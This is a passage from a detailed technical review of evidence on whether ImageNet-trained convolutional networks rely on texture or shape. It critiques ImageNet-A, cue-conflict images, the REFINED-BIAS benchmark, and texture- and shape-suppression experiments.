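To build the ImageNet-A dataset, "Natural Adversarial Examples" downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50. It discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, it allowed each confusion, such as lynx for Persian cat, at most 15 times. Clear photographs were then selected by hand. For dragonflies, the first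 filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and selection by hand left 80.

People can still recognise most of the objects. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classified about 90% correctly, while a ResNet-50 they trained from scratch scored 2.17%. The ResNet-50 that Hoak and colleagues tested scored 0.00%.

Some of the misclassifications in ImageNet-A are quite uncertain, although Hoak and colleagues describe the photographs as confidently misclassified. The selection ensured low confidence in the correct class but did not require high confidence in a wrong one. One example in the paper is a photograph of an oystercatcher (a wading bird) that the network misclassified with only 12% confidence.

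For each photograph in ImageNet-A, Hoak and colleagues compared its TID texture with the dominant textures of its true class and its predicted class. In more than 90% of the photographs, the texture differed from the dominant texture of the true class. In up to 60%, it matched the dominant texture of the predicted class but not that of the true class. Hoak and colleagues conclude that natural adversarial examples result from texture bias.

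TID would produce these figures for almost any set of errors. ResNet-50 misclassified every photograph in ImageNet-A, and TID takes the texture largely from the predicted class, so the texture can match the true class only if the two classes share one. If the 56 textures were equally common and the errors were random, the texture would differ from that of the true class in 55 out of 56 photographs, or 98%. With only ten equally common textures, the figure would still be 90%.

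The way Hendrycks and colleagues chose the 200 classes probably increases the disagreement. They wanted errors that people would consider serious, so they avoided distinctions such as Norwich terrier versus Norfolk terrier, where both classes would have the same texture.

A useful comparison would be the photographs in ImageNet's ordinary validation set that ResNet-50 misclassifies. If about 90% of those also had a texture that didn't match their true class, the result would not be specific to natural adversarial examples.

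Hoak and colleagues also found that the highest TID similarity was greater on average for ImageNet-A than for the validation set, and concluded that ImageNet-A photographs are more textured. The result shows that the network's outputs for these photographs are more like its outputs for texture images, which its errors alone do not guarantee. But both kinds of image are unfamiliar to the network, so the similarity could also arise because the network favours certain classes when no class fits well. Testing photographs of unfamiliar objects with smooth, plain surfaces would help separate the two explanations.

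Hoak and colleagues noticed that several ImageNet-A photographs that ResNet-50 had labelled "honeycomb" showed unrelated objects with very similar surfaces. This observation, which does not use TID, is the most direct evidence in the paper. It suggests a real texture effect, at least for honeycombs, but a few selected examples cannot show how common it is. A fairer test would mix all the photographs labelled "honeycomb" with other ImageNet-A photographs and ask people who don't know the predictions which ones have a honeycomb-like surface.

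### Other explanations for the errors

Hendrycks and colleagues thought networks rely too heavily on colour and texture in some photographs, including several of dragonflies. They also saw other causes of error, such as networks associating snow with shovels and wood with nails, or confusing tricycles with circles.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, examined the role of the background. They drew 100 photographs at random from ImageNet-A and made heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to a network's predictions. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, the highlighted region did not overlap the object. They then trained detectors, which locate objects before naming them. One network's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 7.4% to 22.3% when they used it as part of a detector and kept the image size the same.

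Framing also affects accuracy. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) increased ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% just by enlarging each photograph and keeping the centre.

Neither finding rules out texture. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a network labelled a stingray "volcano" because of its surroundings, which it may well have recognised by their texture. Enlarging a photograph removes some of the background but also changes the scale of every texture. TID gives one label to the whole photograph, so it does not show whether the texture is on the object or behind it.

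Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a network trained on images whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings to reduce reliance on texture. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A was only 0.13 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary ResNet-50. If texture were the main cause of the errors, one would expect a larger improvement, unless the training did not reduce the kind of texture reliance that caused them or the photographs were difficult for several reasons.

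### Texture labels from another source

To avoid circularity, the texture labels have to come from something other than the classifier under test. Human raters are the obvious choice, and *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) provides such labels for the whole ImageNet validation set. Annotators compared each photograph with three typical photographs of its class and marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background, colour or texture. The researchers then used the annotators' written comments to pick the main difference for each photograph.

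For each factor, they calculated an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on photographs with the factor}}{1 - \text{accuracy on all photographs}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. For texture, ResNet-50's ratio was 2.48. If its overall accuracy is 76%, its accuracy on photographs with an unusual texture is about 40%. This large difference does not depend on TID.

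However, texture was the main difference in only 283 of the 50,000 photographs. The annotators had a separate category for patterns. Their instructions gave a sheared sheep as an example of a different texture and a striped object as an example of a different pattern, though stripes count as a texture in DTD and PTD. Pattern was the main difference in 5,938 photographs, and networks did better than average on those. So the results suggest that some unusual surfaces cause problems for networks, but not that unusual stripes or dots do.

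The labels also depend partly on the classifier. The typical photographs were the ones that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence, so "unusual" partly means unlike what ResNet-50 recognises best. This link is much weaker than in TID, because people still judged the texture by eye. ImageNet's own labels were also less accurate for the same factors that led networks to make more errors, so some of the apparent errors on unusual textures may be correct classifications of mislabelled photographs.

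A future study could ask people to label small patches from inside each object without showing them the rest of the photograph, so they couldn't infer "hairy" from the outline of a dog. A separate texture classifier could label the textures more cheaply. Hoak and colleagues decided against one because it could add its own biases, and because they wanted to know how the object classifier itself interprets textures. TID is reasonable for that purpose, but its results cannot serve as an independent measure of what is in the photograph.

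The separate classifier should preferably not start from a network trained on ImageNet, since it might inherit the same associations. For the same reason, using one ImageNet network's TID labels to test another would not solve the problem. Networks tend to make mistakes on the same photographs, as other networks' low scores on ImageNet-A show.

### Changing only the texture

Even with perfect texture labels, the comparison would still be between different photographs, and sheared sheep differ from woolly ones in shape as well as texture. Changing only the texture of one object avoids this problem.

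Computer graphics make it easy to change only an object's texture. *PUG* (2023) includes a dataset called *PUG: Animals*, which shows 70 animals in every combination of 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. If a network recognises an elephant with its normal skin but not with a grass texture, and the background, size and camera angle are the same, the change of texture caused the error.

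In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) similarly put seven animal skins, including zebra and crocodile, on 3D models of objects such as mugs and teapots. The new skins reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy by 90% to 95% on images it had originally classified correctly. Its predictions matched the skin more often than the object, with exceptions such as a pitcher, which the network most often labelled "vase".

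This is much better evidence of a texture effect than the dominant-texture results, because only the texture changed. But the new textures were all strongly linked to other classes, so the experiment mainly tests texture preference, not whether the network can recognise a mug without its usual surface. Replacing that surface with plain wood or blue paint would test this better.

Rendered objects may also look artificial. To check their simulations, Leclerc and colleagues recreated rendered scenes with real objects in a studio and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both versions or wrong on both. The objects had their ordinary surfaces, so the check does not show whether a real mug with a zebra skin would give the same results as a rendered one.

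Image generators can now make similar changes to real photographs. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the colour or material of objects while keeping their shape and position. They warn that such edits often leak into other parts of the picture, which they limit by using a mask of the object. They tested models that outline objects rather than classify whole images, but the same method could work for classifiers.

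A study of this kind would need at least three versions of each photograph: the original, one in which the generator redraws the object with its usual texture, and one with a different but plausible texture. Suppose a classifier gets 76% of the originals right, 72% of the redrawn ones and 65% of those with a new texture. The editing itself then lowers accuracy by 4 points, and the change of texture lowers it by another 7. A fourth version would show how much further accuracy falls when the new texture is strongly linked to another class.

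## Testing preference with images whose shape and texture conflict

Geirhos and colleagues used cue-conflict images, such as the cat in elephant skin, because CNNs' poor results on simpler tests had two possible explanations. Their four CNNs recognised nearly all the ordinary photographs of objects but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings of the same objects. The networks may have needed the missing texture, or they may have failed because they had never been trained on drawings. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs, so the lack of training on drawings is less likely to explain how the networks classify them.

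### How style transfer combines two pictures

The researchers made the images using style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) introduced in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. The method takes a content image, such as a cat, and a style image, such as elephant skin. It adjusts the pixels of a third image until a trained CNN's responses to it match those to the cat in layout and those to the skin in overall statistics.

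The statistics are a table of averages called the Gram matrix. Let $F_\ell(x)$ be the responses of layer $\ell$ to image $x$, with a row for each of $M_\ell$ positions and a column for each filter. Then

$$G_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{M_\ell} F_\ell(x)^T F_\ell(x)$$

Each entry of the Gram matrix multiplies the responses of two filters at the same position and averages the products over all positions. Suppose there are four positions, and two filters both respond with strength 1 at the first two and 0 at the others. Their entry is $(1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5$, and it would be the same if both responded only at the last two positions. If one filter responds only at the first two positions and the other only at the last two, the entry is 0. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where they occur in the image.

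For a content image $x_C$ and a style image $x_S$, the method looks for the image $\hat{x}$ that minimises

$$\alpha\,\|F_c(\hat{x}) - F_c(x_C)\|^2 + \beta \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\|G_\ell(\hat{x}) - G_\ell(x_S)\|^2$$

apart from some constants. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017) describes the two parts as the content loss and the style loss, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as their weights. According to *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016), the original version uses VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN. The content comes from one layer in the fourth of the network's five blocks, and the Gram matrices come from the first layer of every block.

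A single response in the fifth block depends on a region up to 156 pixels wide, in conflict images of only 224 by 224 pixels. The Gram matrix discards the region's position but not its contents, so the "texture" can include a clock face or the back of a chair. VGG-19 also determines whether two textures match, which may make the textures especially easy for similar networks to recognise. VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, had the strongest texture preference of the four networks, but a single case is weak evidence.

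### The original experiment

Geirhos and colleagues combined their 48 textures with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the same 16 categories. From the 7,680 possible pairs, they made five images for each of the $16 \times 16$ combinations of categories, or 1,280 in all. They excluded 80 images from the analysis because the shape and texture belonged to the same category, which left 1,200.

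Ten people saw all the images in a session of about 47 minutes. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds (the main text gives 300, but only 200 fits the total trial length in the appendix). A noise pattern followed to limit further visual processing, and people then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were asked to choose the object category they saw and told that there was no right or wrong answer.

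The researchers gave the networks the same images and converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the 16 categories. The conversion averages the probabilities of the classes that belong to a category, such as Indian and African elephant, and ignores classes that belong to none (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022, *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*).

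The shape-bias score counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

| | Shape decisions | Texture decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and the very compact SqueezeNet showed a preference similar to that of these four networks, as did a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. But all the results depend on the same 48 textures, each used in about 27 images, so a few unusually easy or difficult textures could shift the scores of every network.

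The choice of source images also gave texture an advantage. Object photographs and texture images were used only if all four networks classified them correctly. The networks had to recognise the texture images without the help of an object's shape, but they could have used texture to recognise the object photographs too. A network that recognised the cat by its fur would have had little left to identify it by once the fur was replaced with elephant skin. A fairer selection would also have required the networks to recognise each object from its shape alone.

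### What the score leaves out

Suppose a network's predictions match the shape in 8% of the conflict images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is $8/(8+2) = 0.8$. A network whose predictions match the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same score, although it classifies ten times as many images by one of the two cues. Kim and colleagues use this example to argue that the score measures which cue a network favours but not how well it uses either.

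Low accuracy is common in practice. Kim and colleagues found that when ImageNet-trained CNNs chose among all their labels, they named the shape class for only 4% of the conflict images on average and the texture class for 21%. The other three quarters of the images do not affect the score. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

A network's shape bias score can also rise when the network gets worse. Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several ResNets with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2. This lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs but raised their shape bias on the conflict images. The simplest explanation is that they lost the ability to recognise textures faster than the ability to recognise shapes, which would not bring them closer to human vision.

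The original result is meaningful despite these problems. If a network's answer matches the texture in most of the images where it matches either cue, the network prefers texture on those images. But researchers need to report the two accuracies with the score, particularly when they use it to compare networks.

### Colour, outlines and backgrounds

Burgert and colleagues found colours and pieces of outline in the textures, which makes the networks' answers hard to interpret. A network that answers "chair" for a boat drawn in the texture of chairs may be responding to the shape of a chair leg. This is plausible because the Gram matrices are computed from features that cover wide regions of the image, and Kim and colleagues found some statistical support for it. Across classes, the networks' accuracy on the transferred textures was partly related to their accuracy on pure shape images. The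 two should be unrelated if the textures contained no shape.

Burgert and colleagues also point out that style transfer applies texture to the background as well as the object. A CNN adds up evidence from all over an image. If a cat fills 40% of the image, elephant skin still covers the whole picture, while the evidence for "cat" comes only from the cat's outline and features.

Tartaglini and colleagues had already tested this by fading the background of the 1,200 conflict images to white in steps. They also measured preference differently, using a method modeled on a test for young children. Each trial has three pictures: an anchor, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. The trial counts as a shape decision if the network's internal representation of the anchor is closer to that of the shape match than to that of the texture match. The network does not have to name anything,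 so the researchers never have to discard a trial.

With the original background, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match in only 2% of trials. With a white background, it chose the shape match slightly more often than the texture match. A vision transformer (a network that compares image patches with one another instead of sliding filters over the image) chose the shape match in 70% to 80% of trials. The pattern was very similar when the researchers repeated the test with the original classification method.

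This is good evidence that the background matters a great deal, but the new numbers don't measure preference alone either. A white background removes some of the texture and also makes the outline much easier to see. Filling the background with an unrelated texture would help separate the two effects. The shape match also came from the same source picture as the anchor, so their outlines coincided exactly. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights, which had learned nothing about objects, preferred shape in this test. When the researchers moved the shapes to random positions, all the networks still chose shape more often than texture, so the overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

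Geirhos and colleagues had run a related check in 2018, using object silhouettes filled with textures on a white background. The CNNs' texture preference was weaker on these images, but they said the result was hard to interpret because shape and texture were less clearly separated.

### The comparison with people

The claim that people and CNNs classify images in fundamentally different ways depends on the human score of 95.9% as well as the networks' scores. Burgert and colleagues note that the icons on the answer screen were silhouettes. Someone unsure whether to answer "cat" or "elephant" might have picked the icon that looked most like the picture. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shapes and choose the texture, and these people still tended to choose the shape. They saw the same icons, so the control does not answer the objection,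 but repeating the test with written category names would. The icons cannot have influenced the networks, so the objection does not apply to the CNNs' preference for texture.

Kim and colleagues offer another reason why people rarely chose the texture: they may not have recognised it. In an online survey, 22 people named both the shape class and the texture class of conflict images. They got 78% of the shapes right and only 42% of the textures. The researchers also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

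$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of pairs of people who gave the same answer and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people used all 16 categories equally often, chance agreement would be 1/16, and a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two people gave the same texture answer only about a third of the time.

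The same finding may also explain the result of the control experiment, from which Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find it extremely hard to ignore shape. People who cannot tell what a texture is have little choice but to rely on the shape.

Some of this difficulty comes from how shape and texture are mixed. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard with elephant-skin texture whose keys have almost disappeared, and a bear made invisible by clock textures. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance two numerical losses, but there is no reason to expect equal losses to make the two cues equally visible. If the shape isn't visible, choosing the texture label is weak evidence that a classifier prefers texture.

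Viewing time may also matter. Felix Wichmann and Wieland Brendel, two of the three senior authors on the 2018 study, returned to the subject in February 2026 with Wolff, Klein and colleagues in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. This is the closest thing to a reply from the original team, though it does not discuss Burgert and colleagues' critique and came out a month before Kim and colleagues' paper. Wolff and colleagues keep the shape-bias score but concede that it ignores accuracy, so a network could score well by recognising a few shapes and giving nonsense answers otherwise.

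Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images before showing them to already trained networks. The shape bias of OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large open version of CLIP, rose from 0.60 to 0.96, which is the human score. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached 0.80 with slightly more blur. The researchers argue that the blur imitates what the human eye and early visual system pass on when a small picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. If they are right, the original experiment gave the networks fine detail that people could not use.

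Shape bias almost inevitably rises when blur removes the texture, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the networks had become more like people. The pattern of errors is more informative. Wolff and colleagues measured how often a network and a person got the same images wrong, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the blur raised OpenCLIP's agreement with people from 0.28 to 0.37. People agree with one another at 0.43 on average, so the blur closed a little over half of the gap.

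### The restricted set of answers

Kim and colleagues' remaining objection is to the conversion to 16 categories. Suppose a network's first choice for an image is "rabbit", followed by "cat" and "dog". Rabbit is not among the 16 categories, so the conversion discards it and credits the network with recognising a cat, which was only its second choice.

Restricting the labels can overstate how many cues a network recognises, but it does not explain ResNet-50's texture preference. In Kim and colleagues' own tables, that preference is 0.78 with the restricted set and slightly higher with all the labels, at 0.81 or 0.82 depending on the table.

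### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which never mixes the two cues. It has 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape (such as hourglass and iPod) and ten with a distinctive texture (such as strawberry and brain coral). Each class has 300 source photographs, ten from ImageNet and the rest from the web.

To make a shape image, the researchers cut the object out of its photograph, blurred its surface to suppress the texture, and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cropped patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranged them. People then removed images that came out badly, but the main conclusions were the same without this step.

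For each image, the measure looks at the rank of the correct label among all the labels the network can give. If $r_i$ is the rank for image $i$, the sensitivity to a cue is the average reciprocal rank over the $N$ images that show it:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Suppose a network ranks the correct label first, second and tenth for three shape images. Its shape sensitivity is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.53$. Its accuracy would be 0.33, which treats the second-place and tenth-place ranks as equally wrong. If the ranks for three texture images are 1, 4 and 4, the texture sensitivity is 0.50. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, or $0.50/1.03 \approx 0.48$ in this example.

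The preference is still a ratio, so sensitivities of 0.08 and 0.02 give the same result as 0.8 and 0.2. Kim and colleagues improve on this by reporting the sensitivities as well.

People find the REFINED-BIAS images much easier to recognise than the conflict images. Of the 88 survey participants, 66 saw REFINED-BIAS and 22 saw the conflict images. Accuracy on REFINED-BIAS was 99% for shape and 87% for texture, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. Part of the improvement must come from showing one cue at a time, since two competing cues would make even a well-made image harder to recognise. The participants were people from the researchers' lab and their acquaintances, which matters less for recognising objects such as strawberries than it might for other tasks.

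Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50 on REFINED-BIAS, but the sensitivities in their tables give 0.50. The tables also list the figure for the conflict images as 0.78 rather than 0.77. These differences are too small to matter, and the result varies much more between networks. The last column here is calculated from the two sensitivities.

| Network | Texture preference, conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Texture preference, REFINED-BIAS |
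|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

BagNet-9 classifies images from patches of nine by nine pixels, which are too small to show an object's outline, so its near-zero shape sensitivity suggests that the test works. The old benchmark gave BagNet-9 and BagNet-33 the same score, although BagNet-33 uses larger patches and recognises shapes better. AlexNet, VGG-16 and the BagNets still favour texture on the new images. A preference for texture or shape found in ResNet-50 alone does not describe ImageNet-trained CNNs in general.

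### The comparison of training methods

To check that REFINED-BIAS measures what it should, Kim and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with 31 others trained in different ways. They first stated whether each kind of training should shift the preference toward shape or texture. One kind, shape augmentation, includes training on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with the textures of paintings. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same picture, and adversarial training uses images with small pixel changes meant to cause errors.

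| Training method | Networks | Expected shift | Conflict images | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing or masking images | 8 | shape | texture (p = 0.0003) | shape (p = 0.002) |
| Distorting textures | 5 | shape | shape (p = 0.003) | shape (p = 0.010) |
| Shape augmentation | 3 | shape | unclear (p = 0.181) | shape (p = 0.018) |
| Contrastive learning | 3 | shape | unclear (p = 0.684) | shape (p = 0.009) |
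| Adversarial training | 12 | neither | shape (p = 0.00005) | unclear (p = 0.489) |

REFINED-BIAS matches the expectation in every row, while the conflict images match it in only one. The adversarially trained networks also show the problem with the old shape-bias score. The network trained to withstand the largest changes (by one of two measures of size) had a shape bias of about 0.74 on the conflict images, compared with 0.22 for the standard network. But it had not become better at recognising shapes, since its shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS was 0.43, lower than the standard network's 0.56. Its texture sensitivity was also lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.57.

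The small p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Those for shape augmentation and contrastive learning come from only three networks each. They also match a test that compares each group with the single standard network and treats that network's score as exact. A second ResNet-50, trained the same way from different random weights, could score somewhat differently, and training several would show how much the score varies.

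The expectations are open to dispute as well, especially the one for adversarial training. A network trained to ignore tiny changes to pixels may well learn to pay less attention to fine texture. Wolff and colleagues cite earlier findings that more robust networks rely more on coarse detail. If that is right, we should expect some shift towards shape in a conflict test, and the shift measured with the old benchmark was not an error.

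The outcome also depends on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with less distinctive classes, none of the four methods expected to increase shape preference had a significant effect, whereas adversarial training did (p = 0.006). They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. That may be so, but the reasoning risks being circular, because it judges both the benchmark and the classes by whether they give the expected results. Most ImageNet classes have neither an outline as recognisable as an hourglass's nor a surface as recognisable as a strawberry's.

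### Does REFINED-BIAS still measure preference?

Kim and colleagues raise this question and answer "Yes, but with greater precision." They argue that a network's choice between two cues means little if it could not recognise one of them. Showing each cue in its pure form reveals what the network can use, and they regard a preference based on that as better grounded.

The argument is right about the old images, but a network's ability to use each cue separately does not determine which one it follows when the two conflict. In the made-up example with 4 points for elephant skin and 3 for a cat's outline, either cue alone is enough for the network to choose the matching class. Both sensitivities would be 1 and its texture preference on REFINED-BIAS would be 0.5, even though it would classify every cat in elephant skin as an elephant.

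People are a real example of the same gap. If their accuracies on REFINED-BIAS stand in for sensitivities, their texture preference is $0.87/(0.99 + 0.87) \approx 0.47$, close to ResNet-50's 0.50, but in the conflict experiment people chose texture only 4% of the time. Poor textures and silhouette icons may explain some of the difference, but the new score could not detect a strong preference for shape even if people had one, because they recognise both cues nearly every time.

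A ratio of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mark an even balance between shape and texture either, because the shape images and the texture images show different classes, and the ratio partly reflects how hard each set is. Replacing hourglasses with something harder to draw would raise every network's texture preference. The texture images are probably easier for a CNN, because they consist of pieces of photographs and look more like its training images than the shape images, which are white lines on black. Burgert and colleagues' complaint about colour also applies, since none of the steps removes colour from the patches. A network may recognise a strawberry patch partly because it is red.

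REFINED-BIAS is better understood as a test of whether shape and texture are each sufficient for a classification, and it is a clear improvement for that purpose. Its results show that ResNet-50 can use both about equally well. This does not overturn the finding that ResNet-50 followed texture on the 2018 images, but it makes an inability to recognise shapes a less plausible explanation.

A better test of preference would reintroduce the conflict between shape and texture and control it. A researcher could start with shapes and textures that a network recognises separately, keep the texture inside the object and use a third, neutral texture for the background. The researcher could then increase the strength of the object's texture in steps, from faint to full, to find the point at which the network's answer changes from the shape class to the texture class. People could take the same test,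 with written answers and enough time to see the detail. If the network switched to "elephant" when the elephant-skin texture was still faint, and people did not switch even at full strength, that would be strong evidence that the network's preference differs from theirs.

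## Testing reliance by removing texture

A network that follows texture when shape and texture conflict may not need texture in an ordinary photograph, where both indicate the same class. Burgert and colleagues tested this by degrading one cue at a time and measuring the remaining accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when they broke up the parts of objects than when they smoothed away texture, and they concluded that ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture. With other ways of removing the same cues, accuracy falls more when texture is removed than when shape is.

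### The suppression experiment

Burgert and colleagues used a bilateral filter to suppress texture. The filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours but gives less weight to neighbours of a very different colour. This blurs fur and fabric grain while mostly preserving strong outlines.

To suppress shape, the researchers cut the image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, breaks up an object's outline (its global shape) but leaves many of its parts whole. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts as well (its local shape). To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale. They also had a second method for each cue: Gaussian blur for texture, rotating each square in place for shape, and shuffling the colour channels for colour.

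The score is relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the changed images divided by accuracy on the intact ones. A network that drops from 90% to 72% has a relative accuracy of 80%.

The test set had 800 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 50 in each of 16 everyday categories. Each of 20 people saw only one version of each photograph. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, as in the 2018 experiment, but people chose from written category names instead of silhouette icons and could also answer "not clear". The researchers added up each network's probabilities for all the ImageNet classes in a category and counted an answer as correct only if the total for the right category exceeded 50%.

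| | Accuracy, intact images | Kept, 3 by 3 shuffle | Kept, 6 by 6 shuffle | Kept, texture smoothed | Kept, greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 95.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 93.6% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

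The paper labels some of these figures as relative accuracies in one table and as plain accuracies in others. For the standard ResNet-50, the two measures would differ by less than five points.

Hoak and colleagues concluded that accurate classification requires the textures associated with a class. The 80% figure is evidence against that as a general rule, at least for fine texture and broad categories. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so their results also show that much of the weakness on shuffled images comes from training. But modern training does not always prevent this weakness, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 kept only 24% and 22% of their accuracy on the 6 by 6 shuffle.

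Comparisons down a column are the safest because people and networks saw the same pictures with the same change. When the texture was smoothed, the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%, so the network depended on texture more than people did. The network also lost more accuracy than people did in every other condition. The claim that the network relies more on shape than on texture depends on a comparison along a row, which is fair only if the filter and the shuffling did similar amounts of damage.

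### Unequal doses

Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape each transformation preserved. Their texture score averages the contrast within small windows and the share of fine detail. Their shape score averages two measures of how well the edges match those of the original. An intact image scores 1 on both.

| Transformation | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
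| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Shuffling, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotating squares, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

By these scores, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so even a network that relied equally on both cues would probably have lost more accuracy from the shuffling.

Strengthening the filter until its texture score reached 0.18 would not solve the problem, because the two scores are not on the same scale. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape scores, even though the object is just as easy to recognise.

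The filter also fails to remove bold patterns. It averages over a window 12 pixels wide, so polka dots 20 pixels across and broad zebra stripes remain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about some of the textures with the highest association rates. Kim and colleagues object that the method does not fully account for low-level texture either, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some visible texture remains after filtering.

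Shuffling damages texture, but the score of 1.00 does not reflect this. Cutting a honeycomb with cells 30 pixels wide into 37-pixel squares breaks most of the cells, but the average contrast within small windows stays about the same. The cuts also add edges, which can raise both texture measures. The researchers capped these measures at 1.

To measure the effect of the added edges, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 54%, while shuffling reduced it to 7%. With a 4 by 4 grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. The lines therefore account for much, but not all, of the loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the 8 by 8 lines and 35% with 8 by 8 shuffling. The lines also slightly interrupt the object's contours, so this control does not perfectly isolate the effect of the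 added edges.

The choice of photographs probably made texture look less important than it is. For most categories, the researchers picked photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and a confident network can lose some evidence without changing its answer. The 16 broad categories are also easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 classes, average relative accuracy was 62% with texture smoothed and 24% with local shape disrupted. Disrupting local shape still reduced accuracy more, but the loss from smoothing texture was nearly twice as large as in the main experiment.

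The scoring rule matters less. Taking the most probable category, instead of requiring a probability above 50%, raised the standard ResNet-50's result from 28% to 36% for local shape and from 80% to 84% for texture.

Burgert and colleagues also tested networks pretrained on ImageNet on images with two cues suppressed at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape was left, lower with only texture, and very low with only colour. The networks can therefore classify smoothed greyscale images fairly well. But this ranking of the cues has the same weakness as the main experiment, because the shape-only images were again made with a fairly gentle filter and the texture-only images by shuffling squares.

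### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues tried to put both kinds of suppression on one scale. They described each picture with handcrafted features, which record the strength of detail at several scales in 21 regions, and found the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories on intact images. Let $J$ be the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is the share of this separation that a transformation destroys:

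$$SDI = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{intact}}}$$

If $J$ falls from 4 to 3, for example, the SDI is 0.25.

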